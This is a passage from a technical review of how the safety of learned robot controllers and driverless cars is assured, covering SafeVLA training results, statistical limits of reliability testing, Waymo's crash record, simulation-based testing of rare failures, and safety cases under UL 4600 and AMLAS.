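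Each violation counted as 1, and there were five kinds: getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting objects no longer in view, disturbing fragile items near the target, toppling precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

They started with SPOC, a model that had learned by imitating expert trajectories. One comparison method, FLaRe, trains such a model further with reinforcement learning that rewards only task success. Another, FLaRe-RS, subtracts safety costs from the reward with a fixed weight. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run.

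| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Fetch an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA committed 84 percent fewer safety violations than FLaRe, and its average success rate was 3 percentage points higher. The fixed penalty in FLaRe-RS, however, reduced success by 7 percentage points in finding objects and by more than 15 in fetching them.

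The training scenes mattered as well as the algorithm. When the researchers used the same training method in simple one-room scenes without the planned hazards, violations in the search task rose to 5.0 per run and success fell to 64.5 percent. Both results were worse than with the fixed penalty, which supports the claim that safety depends on early choices about data.

The remaining violations are partly a result of the limit on them. Zhang and colleagues set this limit, d, at 20 percent of FLaRe's violations, which allows about 2.3 per search. They did this to avoid choosing an arbitrary absolute number, but the limit therefore depends on how many violations an earlier robot made, not on how many a household would accept. The trained robot still averaged eight violations per run when fetching.

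Counting all violations equally also hid a possible increase in those involving dangerous equipment. In a breakdown by type, SafeVLA reduced the total from FLaRe's 12.0 per run to 1.8, but dangerous-equipment violations rose from 0.020 to 0.065. These last two numbers are small enough that chance may explain the increase. Still, a training method that counts brushing against a door frame the same as touching a hot stove does not train the controller to avoid the stove more than the door frame. Zhang and colleagues accept that weighting violations by severity is crucial for real deployment and leave it to future work.

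They also ran the pick-up task on a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or violation count. A separate model converted the camera images into object positions for the controller, so the test gives little evidence of how well the trained model works with raw images from a real room.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the penalty on safety cost with a learned version of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. One network estimates from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. Training optimizes for reward when the robot can stay safe and for recovery near the boundary, so the robot never trades one against the other. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced cumulative safety cost by 57 percent and raised the success rate by 0.13 relative to SafeVLA. Because the network only approximates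 the reachability calculation, the method loses the guarantee that an exact calculation provides. The network also learns from safety scores that a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) assigns to scenes, so it will inherit that model's mistakes.

### Safety training in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's published safety training has concentrated on judging a scene before the robot moves. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) told models a robot's limits, such as a payload of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point out objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Leading models of September 2025 broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. The researchers then used supervised learning and reinforcement learning to train models on examples that include written reasoning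 about such limits, and they report that these models did better than every leading model they had tested. The test only involves pointing at objects in pictures, so it does not measure whether a model can handle them without dropping them.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the generation of models released in July 2026. The new VLA model can move an entire humanoid, whereas earlier versions moved only the upper body. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and passes each step to the VLA model. A new benchmark tests whether this planner refuses unsafe steps, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

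*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear, and that it scored better than the previous version on following safety instructions and detecting people. On a separate test of identifying when events happen in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That test did not involve stopping for people, but the warehouse robot and the pedestrian in the earlier example would together cover about 3 m in that time, so an error this large in a protective stop would matter a great deal.

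Google DeepMind does not present the training as a substitute for a rated safety function. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. On a cautious reading, this could include many homes and factories. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company's page about the previous generation of models, compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover. It also says that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A manufacturer that needs a protective stop at SIL 2 would still have to build one separately.

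### Coping with a damaged machine

Training can also prepare a controller for faults in the robot's body. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in the body among the reasons a learned skill may stop working. For legged robots and drones, these changes include a weak motor, a damaged propeller or an unexpected load.

Classical fault-tolerant control handles faults in three steps. A detector compares the machine's response with a model's prediction and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The system then identifies the faulty part and switches to a controller designed for the damaged machine. For example, a quadcopter that loses one of its four propellers can give up control of its heading and spin as it lands.

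The one-variable machine from the discussion of proofs shows how this works. Let dx/dt = x + ku, where k is the motor's strength, equal to 1 in a healthy machine. Near zero the controller uses u = −2x, so deviations shrink. If the strength drops to 0.4, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.2x and deviations grow. At x = 0.5, the rate in a healthy machine would be −0.5, but the detector measures +0.1 and can calculate from this that k = 0.4. The system then switches to u = −5x, which restores the original rate of recovery. But with a maximum command of 2, the weak motor can push no harder than 0.8, so the machine now recovers only from deviations below 0.8 instead of 2.

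Randomised training needs no detector, so the machine loses no time on diagnosis. Developers vary the motor strength between simulated copies of the machine, here from 0.4 to 1, and look for one controller that does well across the range. The rule u = −3x would qualify, because deviations shrink at every strength in the range. With the weakest motor, though, the machine recovers five times more slowly than under the reconfigured controller. If the strength drops to 0.3, outside the training range, deviations grow again.

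Online adaptation can do better than a single compromise. The network also receives a short history of commands and responses, and it learns to estimate from this how the machine has changed. It can then behave like u = −2x with a healthy motor and like u = −5x with a weak one. In effect, the network has learned to diagnose the fault and reconfigure the controller in a single step.

This helps most when the cause of a problem is unclear. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's position estimate may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable, or the motion may have come too late, and the missed grasp alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Several changes can also happen at once. A classical system has to diagnose the problem before it can choose the right controller, whereas a learned one can respond to a mixture of causes that no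 engineer has named.

The classical method is easier to check because engineers can list the faults it covers, test the alarm threshold and verify each replacement controller with the methods used for the original. It also identifies the failed part for the maintenance crew. An adaptive network may compensate for a failing motor so smoothly that nobody notices until the motor stops. A sensible design for a balancing robot would probably combine a conventional detector for known motor failures with a learned controller that keeps the robot upright while the detector identifies the fault.

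The example illustrates the trade-offs but not how often either method would save a real robot. That depends on which motor fails, how suddenly, and what the robot is doing. A drone that loses a propeller high above an empty field has far more time to recover than one flying beside a wall.

### When the input is unfamiliar

Even after safety training, nothing stops a bad command if the model fails in an unfamiliar situation, which is the problem Kim and colleagues pointed out. *VLSA* (2025) likewise argues that methods such as SafeVLA usually treat safety as a soft objective and have no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running.

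SafeVLA's tests give this objection some support. A change of colour should not make a robot less safe, but when Zhang and colleagues changed only the colours in the simulated scenes, violations rose from 0.4 to 1.8 per run in the pick-up task and from under 9 to over 15 in the fetching task. These figures are still well below FLaRe's in ordinary scenes.

SafeVLA did better in other tests. With garbled instructions, its success in finding objects fell to 30 percent, but violations rose only to 2.5 per run. When the researchers made tasks practically impossible, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations and FLaRe 71.7. SafeVLA tended to stop exploring after a while, while FLaRe kept colliding with things. This suggests that the learned caution doesn't depend on understanding the task, which is an advantage in a home.

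The researchers also asked GPT-4 to identify new kinds of unsafe behaviour in the robots' recorded runs. SafeVLA averaged 0.5 instances of these behaviours per run, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. But more than 95 percent of the instances already counted as violations under the original five rules, so this is weak evidence that the training carries over to new hazards. Sinha and colleagues concede that no training will cover every situation a robot may meet.

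Supporters of safety training reply that it is valuable even if it isn't a barrier, because it reduces how often the robot needs one. The protective stop from the earlier example fails on one demand in a thousand, so with one demand an hour it fails about every six weeks. If training reduced demands by 84 percent, as it reduced violations in SafeVLA's simulations, the stop would fail about every eight months.

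This calculation assumes that the remaining demands are no harder for the stop than the ones training removed. Suppose instead that 990 of every 1,000 demands are easy, and the stop always handles them. The other ten are hard, for example because someone steps out from behind a door, and the stop fails on one of them. If training removes 840 easy demands and no hard ones, the robot triggers the stop far less often, but the stop still fails every six weeks. A manufacturer who claims credit for safety training would therefore have to show that the training reduces the hard demands too.

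## Measure how often the system fails

An operator with thousands of robots in service could check this directly by counting how often the protective stop fails before and after the training. Supporters of measurement would assess the whole machine the same way, because the public cares about how often it hurts someone, and anyone can count injuries without understanding the network.

Counting also needs fewer assumptions than the other approaches. Safety filters and proofs depend on a model of the machine, and safety training depends on the hazards that developers put into the data. An injury counts whether the cause was a worn brake pad, a misread sign or a hazard nobody had thought of.

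The best-known record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In an earlier update, when the fleet was driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that estimate is right, keeping the cars off the road for a year until their networks could be explained would have led to about 45 more such crashes.

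### The rule of three

Even a perfect record only limits how high the true failure rate could be. Suppose a machine fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). To find the upper limit, set this chance to 5 percent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5 percent. Testers therefore take 3/n as the 95 percent upper bound, and statisticians call this the rule of three.

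To show fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, a manufacturer needs 30 million failure-free hours, or 3.4 years with 1,000 machines running continuously. The rule also works for separate trials. If a manipulation policy completes 100 trials without failing, the test excludes only failure rates above about 3 percent, so a robot that attempts the task once a minute could still fail nearly twice an hour.

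A single dangerous failure during the test raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The fleet would then need 47 or 63 million hours instead of 30 million. Even a machine with half the permitted failure rate would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. A machine with a tenth of the permitted rate would still have about a one in four chance of at least one such failure.

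### The classic limits

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure, and a single failure would still give them a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

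Testers can try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and using a reliability growth model to predict the repaired program's failure rate from the trend so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

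Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of a command and control system for which a 3.6-fold rise in the estimated time between failures took nearly 12 times as much testing. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, which most growth models ignore. Retraining a network can also introduce new faults.

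Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the machine has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. Higher confidence requires other evidence. A good development process provides some, but less than engineers might hope. If a process has produced an adequate system all ten times engineers used it, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again.

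The limit in this work depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, therefore reject citing it as a fixed figure, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as engineers sometimes do. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

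Cars have an easier target, because they are compared with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than people would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test driving them before release.

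The 11 billion figure is so large partly because 20 percent is a small improvement, and a larger one would take far fewer miles to show. If the cars actually caused 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles of driving would give an 87 percent chance of showing that they are safer.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, mostly while running a taxi service. This is consistent with their conclusion, which was about testing before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that people might not be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were on the road.

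The table covers crashes through June 2026, whoever was at fault. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, calculated as if the human crash rate were known.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
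| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's own intervals use a similar exact method and also allow for uncertainty in the human crash count. This adds little to their width, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

The improvement varies a lot between types of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The pattern has been stable as the fleet has grown. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles also found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians.

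All these reductions depend on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile on Waymo's San Francisco routes as in Phoenix. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

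Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The correction does not affect the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful driver in a new car is a harder standard to beat. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. Insurance claims at least allow a comparison with newer cars. In a study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, bodily injury claims for Waymo's vehicles were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and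 90 percent lower than for those from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

### What the record leaves open

Deaths remain too rare for a firm conclusion. At the national rate, about three deaths would occur in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely show that Waymo is no worse than human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles, and it does not report deaths separately. Instead, it cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

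The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Some results for single cities are weaker than they look. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes on average over the same distance, with a 15 percent chance of having none.

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The cars' record is therefore weak evidence of how safely they would drive in a snowy village, or of how safely another company's cars drive.

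Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, has objected that Waymo had covered only about 0.004 percent of the distance Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today. This is a weak statistical objection because precision depends on how many crashes the smaller group has, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. The objection is stronger for deaths, which are very few, and for conditions the cars have rarely driven in.

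A driverless taxi has no driver to injure and is sometimes empty, which lowers its injury count without preventing any crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in an empty car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent. This seems a good answer, but it covers only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

The statistics also assume that the system stays the same. In a mailing-list exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini defends the RAND calculation but states explicitly that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo combines all its software versions to get enough miles, so its totals describe a mixture of versions and may not hold for the next one.

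Waymo uses a separate safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash counts only afterwards, to check whether that process worked.

### Comparing robot policies

Most robot developers have data from hundreds of trials rather than hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose policy A folds a towel correctly in 40 out of 50 trials and policy B in 45. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 66 to 90 percent for A and 78 to 97 percent for B. The true difference between the two rates could plausibly be anything from 4 percentage points in A's favour to 24 in B's. If the true success rates are 80 and 90 percent, the developers need about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

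Developers can run the policies in random order, so that fading light or a worn gripper affects both equally. The person who resets the towel and scores the result should not know which policy is running. Starting both policies from the same towel positions removes some of the luck, but a small test can still be inconclusive. Even if B succeeded everywhere A did and in five more positions, two equally good policies would produce a split at least that one-sided about 6 percent of the time by chance.

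Developers also have to decide when to stop testing. If they check for a significant difference between two policies at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they find one, their chance of a false alarm rises from 5 percent to about 19 percent. Sequential tests avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, so developers can still stop early when one policy is clearly better.

A higher success rate does not show that a robot is safer. One policy might fold more towels than another and also hit more people, and 50 trials would probably include no injuries with either policy. Kolhar (2026) argues in *We know how to build smarter robots* that engineers can no longer list every case to test when robots are trained by reinforcement learning. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI writing in a personal capacity, recommends running huge numbers of random simulations,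 testing in deliberately difficult environments, and setting formal limits on what the robot may do.

### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful cases. If a car hits the car ahead in one of every 100,000 simulated drives, a tester would need about 10 million drives to see 100 crashes. The standard error would then be 10 percent of the estimated crash rate.

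Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur. Suppose all the crashes happen when the gap is short and the car in front brakes hard. This combination occurs in one drive out of 1,000, and 1 percent of those drives end in a crash. If the tester simulates only this combination, 10,000 drives produce about 100 crashes. The tester then multiplies the 1 percent crash rate by 0.001, the combination's share of ordinary driving, and gets back to one in 100,000. More generally, each simulated drive x counts with the weight

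w(x) = f(x)/q(x)

where f(x) is its probability in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the test.

The tester first has to find the dangerous situations. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, describes a method from a 2026 paper. After each run, a statistical model updates its estimate of the boundary between safe and unsafe outcomes and selects the next run near that boundary. The tester then draws some runs from the dangerous region and the rest from ordinary operation, in case the model has missed other dangerous situations. The weighted results give an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9 percent. DNV reports that the method gave tighter bounds than random testing in simulations of adaptive cruise control and of a drone holding its height.

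Runs from ordinary operation matter because a crash could also happen where nobody expected it. Suppose the tester adds 10,000 ordinary drives to the example and sees no crashes outside the dangerous combination. By the rule of three, such crashes could still happen in up to 3 in 10,000 drives, which is 30 times the estimated total crash rate. Targeted testing therefore greatly improves the estimate, but it improves the guarantee much less unless the tester can show that the rest of the driving is safe.

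Adaptive stress testing searches for failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. A learning algorithm chooses each disturbance the system faces, such as a gust, a sensor error or another driver's braking. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for using unlikely disturbances. For example, a crash caused by a one in 1,000 sensor glitch followed by one in 100 hard braking, a combined probability of 10⁻⁵, would score higher than a crash caused by ten smaller errors in a row with a one in five chance each, a combined probability of about 10⁻⁷. Engineers learn the most likely way to crash that the search could find and can try to fix it. They don't learn the total failure rate, because there may be many other ways to crash.

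Errors in the simulator affect the results of both methods. If the simulator overestimates the warehouse robot's braking, some simulated safe stops would be collisions in reality, and running more simulations won't correct this. The assumed mix of situations matters just as much. If drivers in the real city brake hard at short gaps twice as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. DNV therefore describes its bound as conditional on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions.

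Cheap computing has made this problem more prominent. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that testers could simulate far more operation than in 1993, and that the main doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the software that judges whether each run passed. Suppose that in one drive out of 10,000, the simulator shows a near miss where a real car would crash. The real crash rate is then at least one in 10,000, even if the simulated rate is one in 10 million. To show that such mismatches occur in fewer than one in 10,000 drives, the tester would need about 30,000 real drives without a mismatch.

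## Argue the whole system's safety in a safety case

All the evidence described so far depends on assumptions that it cannot confirm, such as the accuracy of a simulator or a sensor. Supporters of safety cases conclude that no single proof, filter or statistic is enough. They want developers to combine all the evidence in one written argument, state what each part assumes, and let independent reviewers challenge the argument.

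Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write the safety-case standard UL 4600, is a prominent advocate of this view. In June 2026 he told a conference on autonomous vehicles that testing alone does not make a machine safe. James (2026) reports in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* that Koopman said anyone building such machines needs basic knowledge of safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction. A well-trained navigation policy is little help if an intruder can switch off the robot's scanner, or if workers tape over the scanner because it stops the robot too often.

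Koopman accepts fleet statistics as evidence but not as the whole argument. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a lower injury total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars covering the same distance would injure 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 30 percent, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 25 percent. Waymo's record shows no such transfer, since its injury crashes with pedestrians fell more than its total injury crashes, but establishing this required separate figures for pedestrians.

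Koopman (2025) also argues in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* that the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too weak. He compares it to calling food non-toxic, which is a weaker claim than calling it edible.

### A safety case for a warehouse robot

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of a safety case. Developers begin with a claim about the system and break it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test report. They explain the strategy behind each division and state the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions it relies on. Many developers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for this purpose.

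The warehouse robot from the discussion of supervisors, now with a learned navigation policy, can serve as an example. The context is a flat warehouse closed to the public, where the robot travels at up to 1.5 m/s. The top claim is that the robot hits a person with a force above 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg, less than once per million operating hours. The force threshold and the rate are both illustrative. The strategy is to show that the robot almost always stops before a person reaches it, so that any remaining contact comes from the person's own movement. The argument needs four subclaims.

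| Part | Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | It rejects every command that would leave the robot unable to stop before a person walking at 1.6 m/s reaches it | Proof of the switching rule, timing tests | At most one approach in 10,000 is faster than 1.6 m/s |
| Sensing | The scanner detects every person at least 2.1 m away | Tests with people standing, crouching and pushing trolleys | Nobody steps out from behind a rack closer than 2.1 m |
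| Braking | The robot brakes at 3 m/s² or more within 0.2 s | Braking tests with a full load | The floor is dry |
| Training data | The data cover the warehouse well enough that the policy needs the supervisor at most once a week | Audit of the data, 500 trial hours without an intervention | Layout and traffic stay similar to those in the data and the trial |

Writing the argument down makes it easier to see what happens if an assumption is wrong. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 2 m/s², as in the earlier example, it can still be moving at about 0.6 m/s when the person reaches it, even though the supervisor worked as specified.

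The numbers in the subclaims also depend on one another. If the policy needed the supervisor every hour, the supervisor, scanner and brakes together would be allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a million. If it needed the supervisor once a week, they would be allowed to fail on about one in 6,000. Training data that make demands rarer therefore belong in the argument, even though the supervisor is there so that the policy need not be trusted. But as with safety training, the developers would have to show that the remaining demands are no harder than the ones they removed.

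A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and confidence that all of them are true falls as their number grows. If reviewers are 95 percent sure of each of four subclaims, they can be only 80 percent sure of all four in the worst case, or about 81 percent sure if any errors are independent.

Developers can reuse parts of earlier arguments. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for systems in which a safety monitor protects against a machine-learning component. This template would suit the supervisor here. Developers fill in the details of their own system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. For example, a braking argument written for a wheeled robot would not suit a robot that falls over when it stops.

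### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out the topics a safety case must cover. According to UL, the organisation behind it, adapting those topics to specialised products is left to future standards. Each numbered clause comes with more detailed prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended, and some of which describe pitfalls (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024).

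The standard does not prescribe a design. For example, it does not require lidar, according to one of its organisers quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Developers had complained about its hundreds of pages, and Koopman replied that they only need to address the items that matter for their product. The standard is long so that developers don't overlook a relevant item. A prompt about dirty sensors, for instance, might make the warehouse team realise that it had tested only clean scanners.

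Because UL 4600 sets no maximum acceptable risk, two manufacturers could follow it carefully and still choose very different force limits or failure rates. Reviewers can check that each manufacturer has justified its choice, but they must also judge whether the justification is good enough.

In *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation*, UL Solutions, UL's commercial arm, recommends extending safety cases and related methods from driverless cars to humanoids and autonomous forklifts. It argues that these methods give robot makers a proven way to assess their machines before use. However, it sells such assessments, and the article presents no results from robots.

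### Building the argument for a learned component

UL 4600 covers the whole product. Researchers at the University of York have developed a more detailed method for the learned part, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which ends with a piece of the safety argument:

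1. **Scoping.** Developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. In the York example, a car's detector has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. The component's share can be smaller if a conventional sensor does part of the job.
2. **Requirements.** Developers translate this into something they can measure on the model's outputs. One such requirement is that each box the detector draws around a pedestrian is at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
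3. **Data.** Developers specify what the data must contain, collect them and check them against the specification. They keep separate sets for development and for verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train and test candidate models and justify their choices.
5. **Verification.** Developers check whether the chosen model meets the requirements on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. **Deployment.** Developers install the model in the machine and test whether it still meets the safety requirements from the scoping stage.

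Much of the difficulty lies in the second stage. A detector that drew no boxes would satisfy the requirement about box size, so the developers also need a limit on missed pedestrians. They then have to argue that a detector meeting both limits is accurate enough for the car to brake in time. Testing the model alone cannot establish this, because it also depends on the car's speed and the quality of its brakes.

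Developers often have to go back to earlier stages. If verification shows that the detector misses people in low sunlight, they may have to tighten the requirements, collect more images at dusk and retrain the model. The method therefore runs alongside development, and developers who write the safety case only after finishing the model lose much of its benefit.

Paterson and colleagues use a road-sign detector to show why the machine's surroundings matter. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. The car may also stop in fast traffic if the detector reads a stop sign correctly but places it on the motorway instead of the exit. The second case would count as a success in an accuracy score for sign recognition.

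Developers using AMLAS state in the argument that they assume the requirements from the wider system are correct, and they have to justify those requirements elsewhere. They can do this with SACE, the York group's later method, which covers the complete system in its environment in eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

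AMLAS also focuses on models trained offline from labelled examples, such as image classifiers. The warehouse robot's policy might instead be trained by reinforcement learning, where its actions determine what it observes next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages to such policies. The original method mostly doesn't cover generative models, so a developer of a VLA model would have to do much of the adaptation without a template.

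### Watching for failed assumptions

Some assumptions in a safety case will eventually turn out to be wrong, and UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators to look for signs of this while the product is in use. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports that claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

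Suppose a warehouse company runs 100 robots day and night, and the robots record 20,000 approaches by people each day. The safety case assumes that at most one approach in 10,000 is faster than 1.6 m/s, or two a day. Then the company introduces a bonus for quick picking, workers start to jog, and the robots record ten fast approaches a day.

If one fast approach in 1,000 ends in a dangerous collision, the fleet can now expect one such collision every 100 days. That is about four per million robot-hours, four times the rate the top claim allows. A company that counted only injuries would wait over three months, on average, for its first warning. A company tracking the indicator would notice the problem within a day or two, because ten fast approaches in one day would be extremely unlikely at the assumed rate.

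The braking assumption is just as easy to monitor, because the robot can record its deceleration at every stop. Sensing is harder to monitor because the scanner's log has no record of a person it failed to detect. The company needs another source of information, such as a bumper switch, a second camera or workers' reports of near misses. Indicators also cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, so the company still has to investigate incidents to catch the rest.

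### What reviewers still lack

The National Academies committee says that developers of learned systems still lack many of the tools they need to write a convincing safety case. Its research agenda includes better ways to specify training data, express a model's uncertainty about each input and trace an error to its cause. The committee points out that the validity of a learned component rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, particularly about whether it will recognise unfamiliar inputs. This strengthens the case for monitoring in service, but it also means that the first users bear some of the risk that those assumptions are wrong.

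The National Academies committee found that both methods and institutions were missing. It wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before a product goes into broad use, rather than have regulators investigate after accidents. It proposes reviews similar to those that US universities carry out before experiments on people. A publicly funded body, independent of manufacturers, would collect reports of crashes and near misses and publish its findings. Experts would keep changing the test scenarios so that manufacturers don't simply learn to pass a fixed test.

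A panel at the 2026 SAE World Congress, a conference for vehicle engineers, reached similar conclusions. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the discussion, reports that companies are unsure what evidence regulators will accept and who is liable when a learned system causes harm. Many companies also keep their AI, safety and operations teams apart, so a good model may go into service without adequate monitoring. The panel recommended "layered evidence" from simulation, tests, operation and monitoring. It listed PAS 8800 among useful frameworks but left out UL 4600, which deals directly with how to combine such layers. The paper gives no data on how common these problems are.

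Choosing a top claim can be hard. In one of the panel's examples, a car may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, so a safety case whose top claim is that the car always obeys traffic law could require it to drive less safely. The panel wants developers to publish an order of priority for such conflicts.

### What outsiders can check

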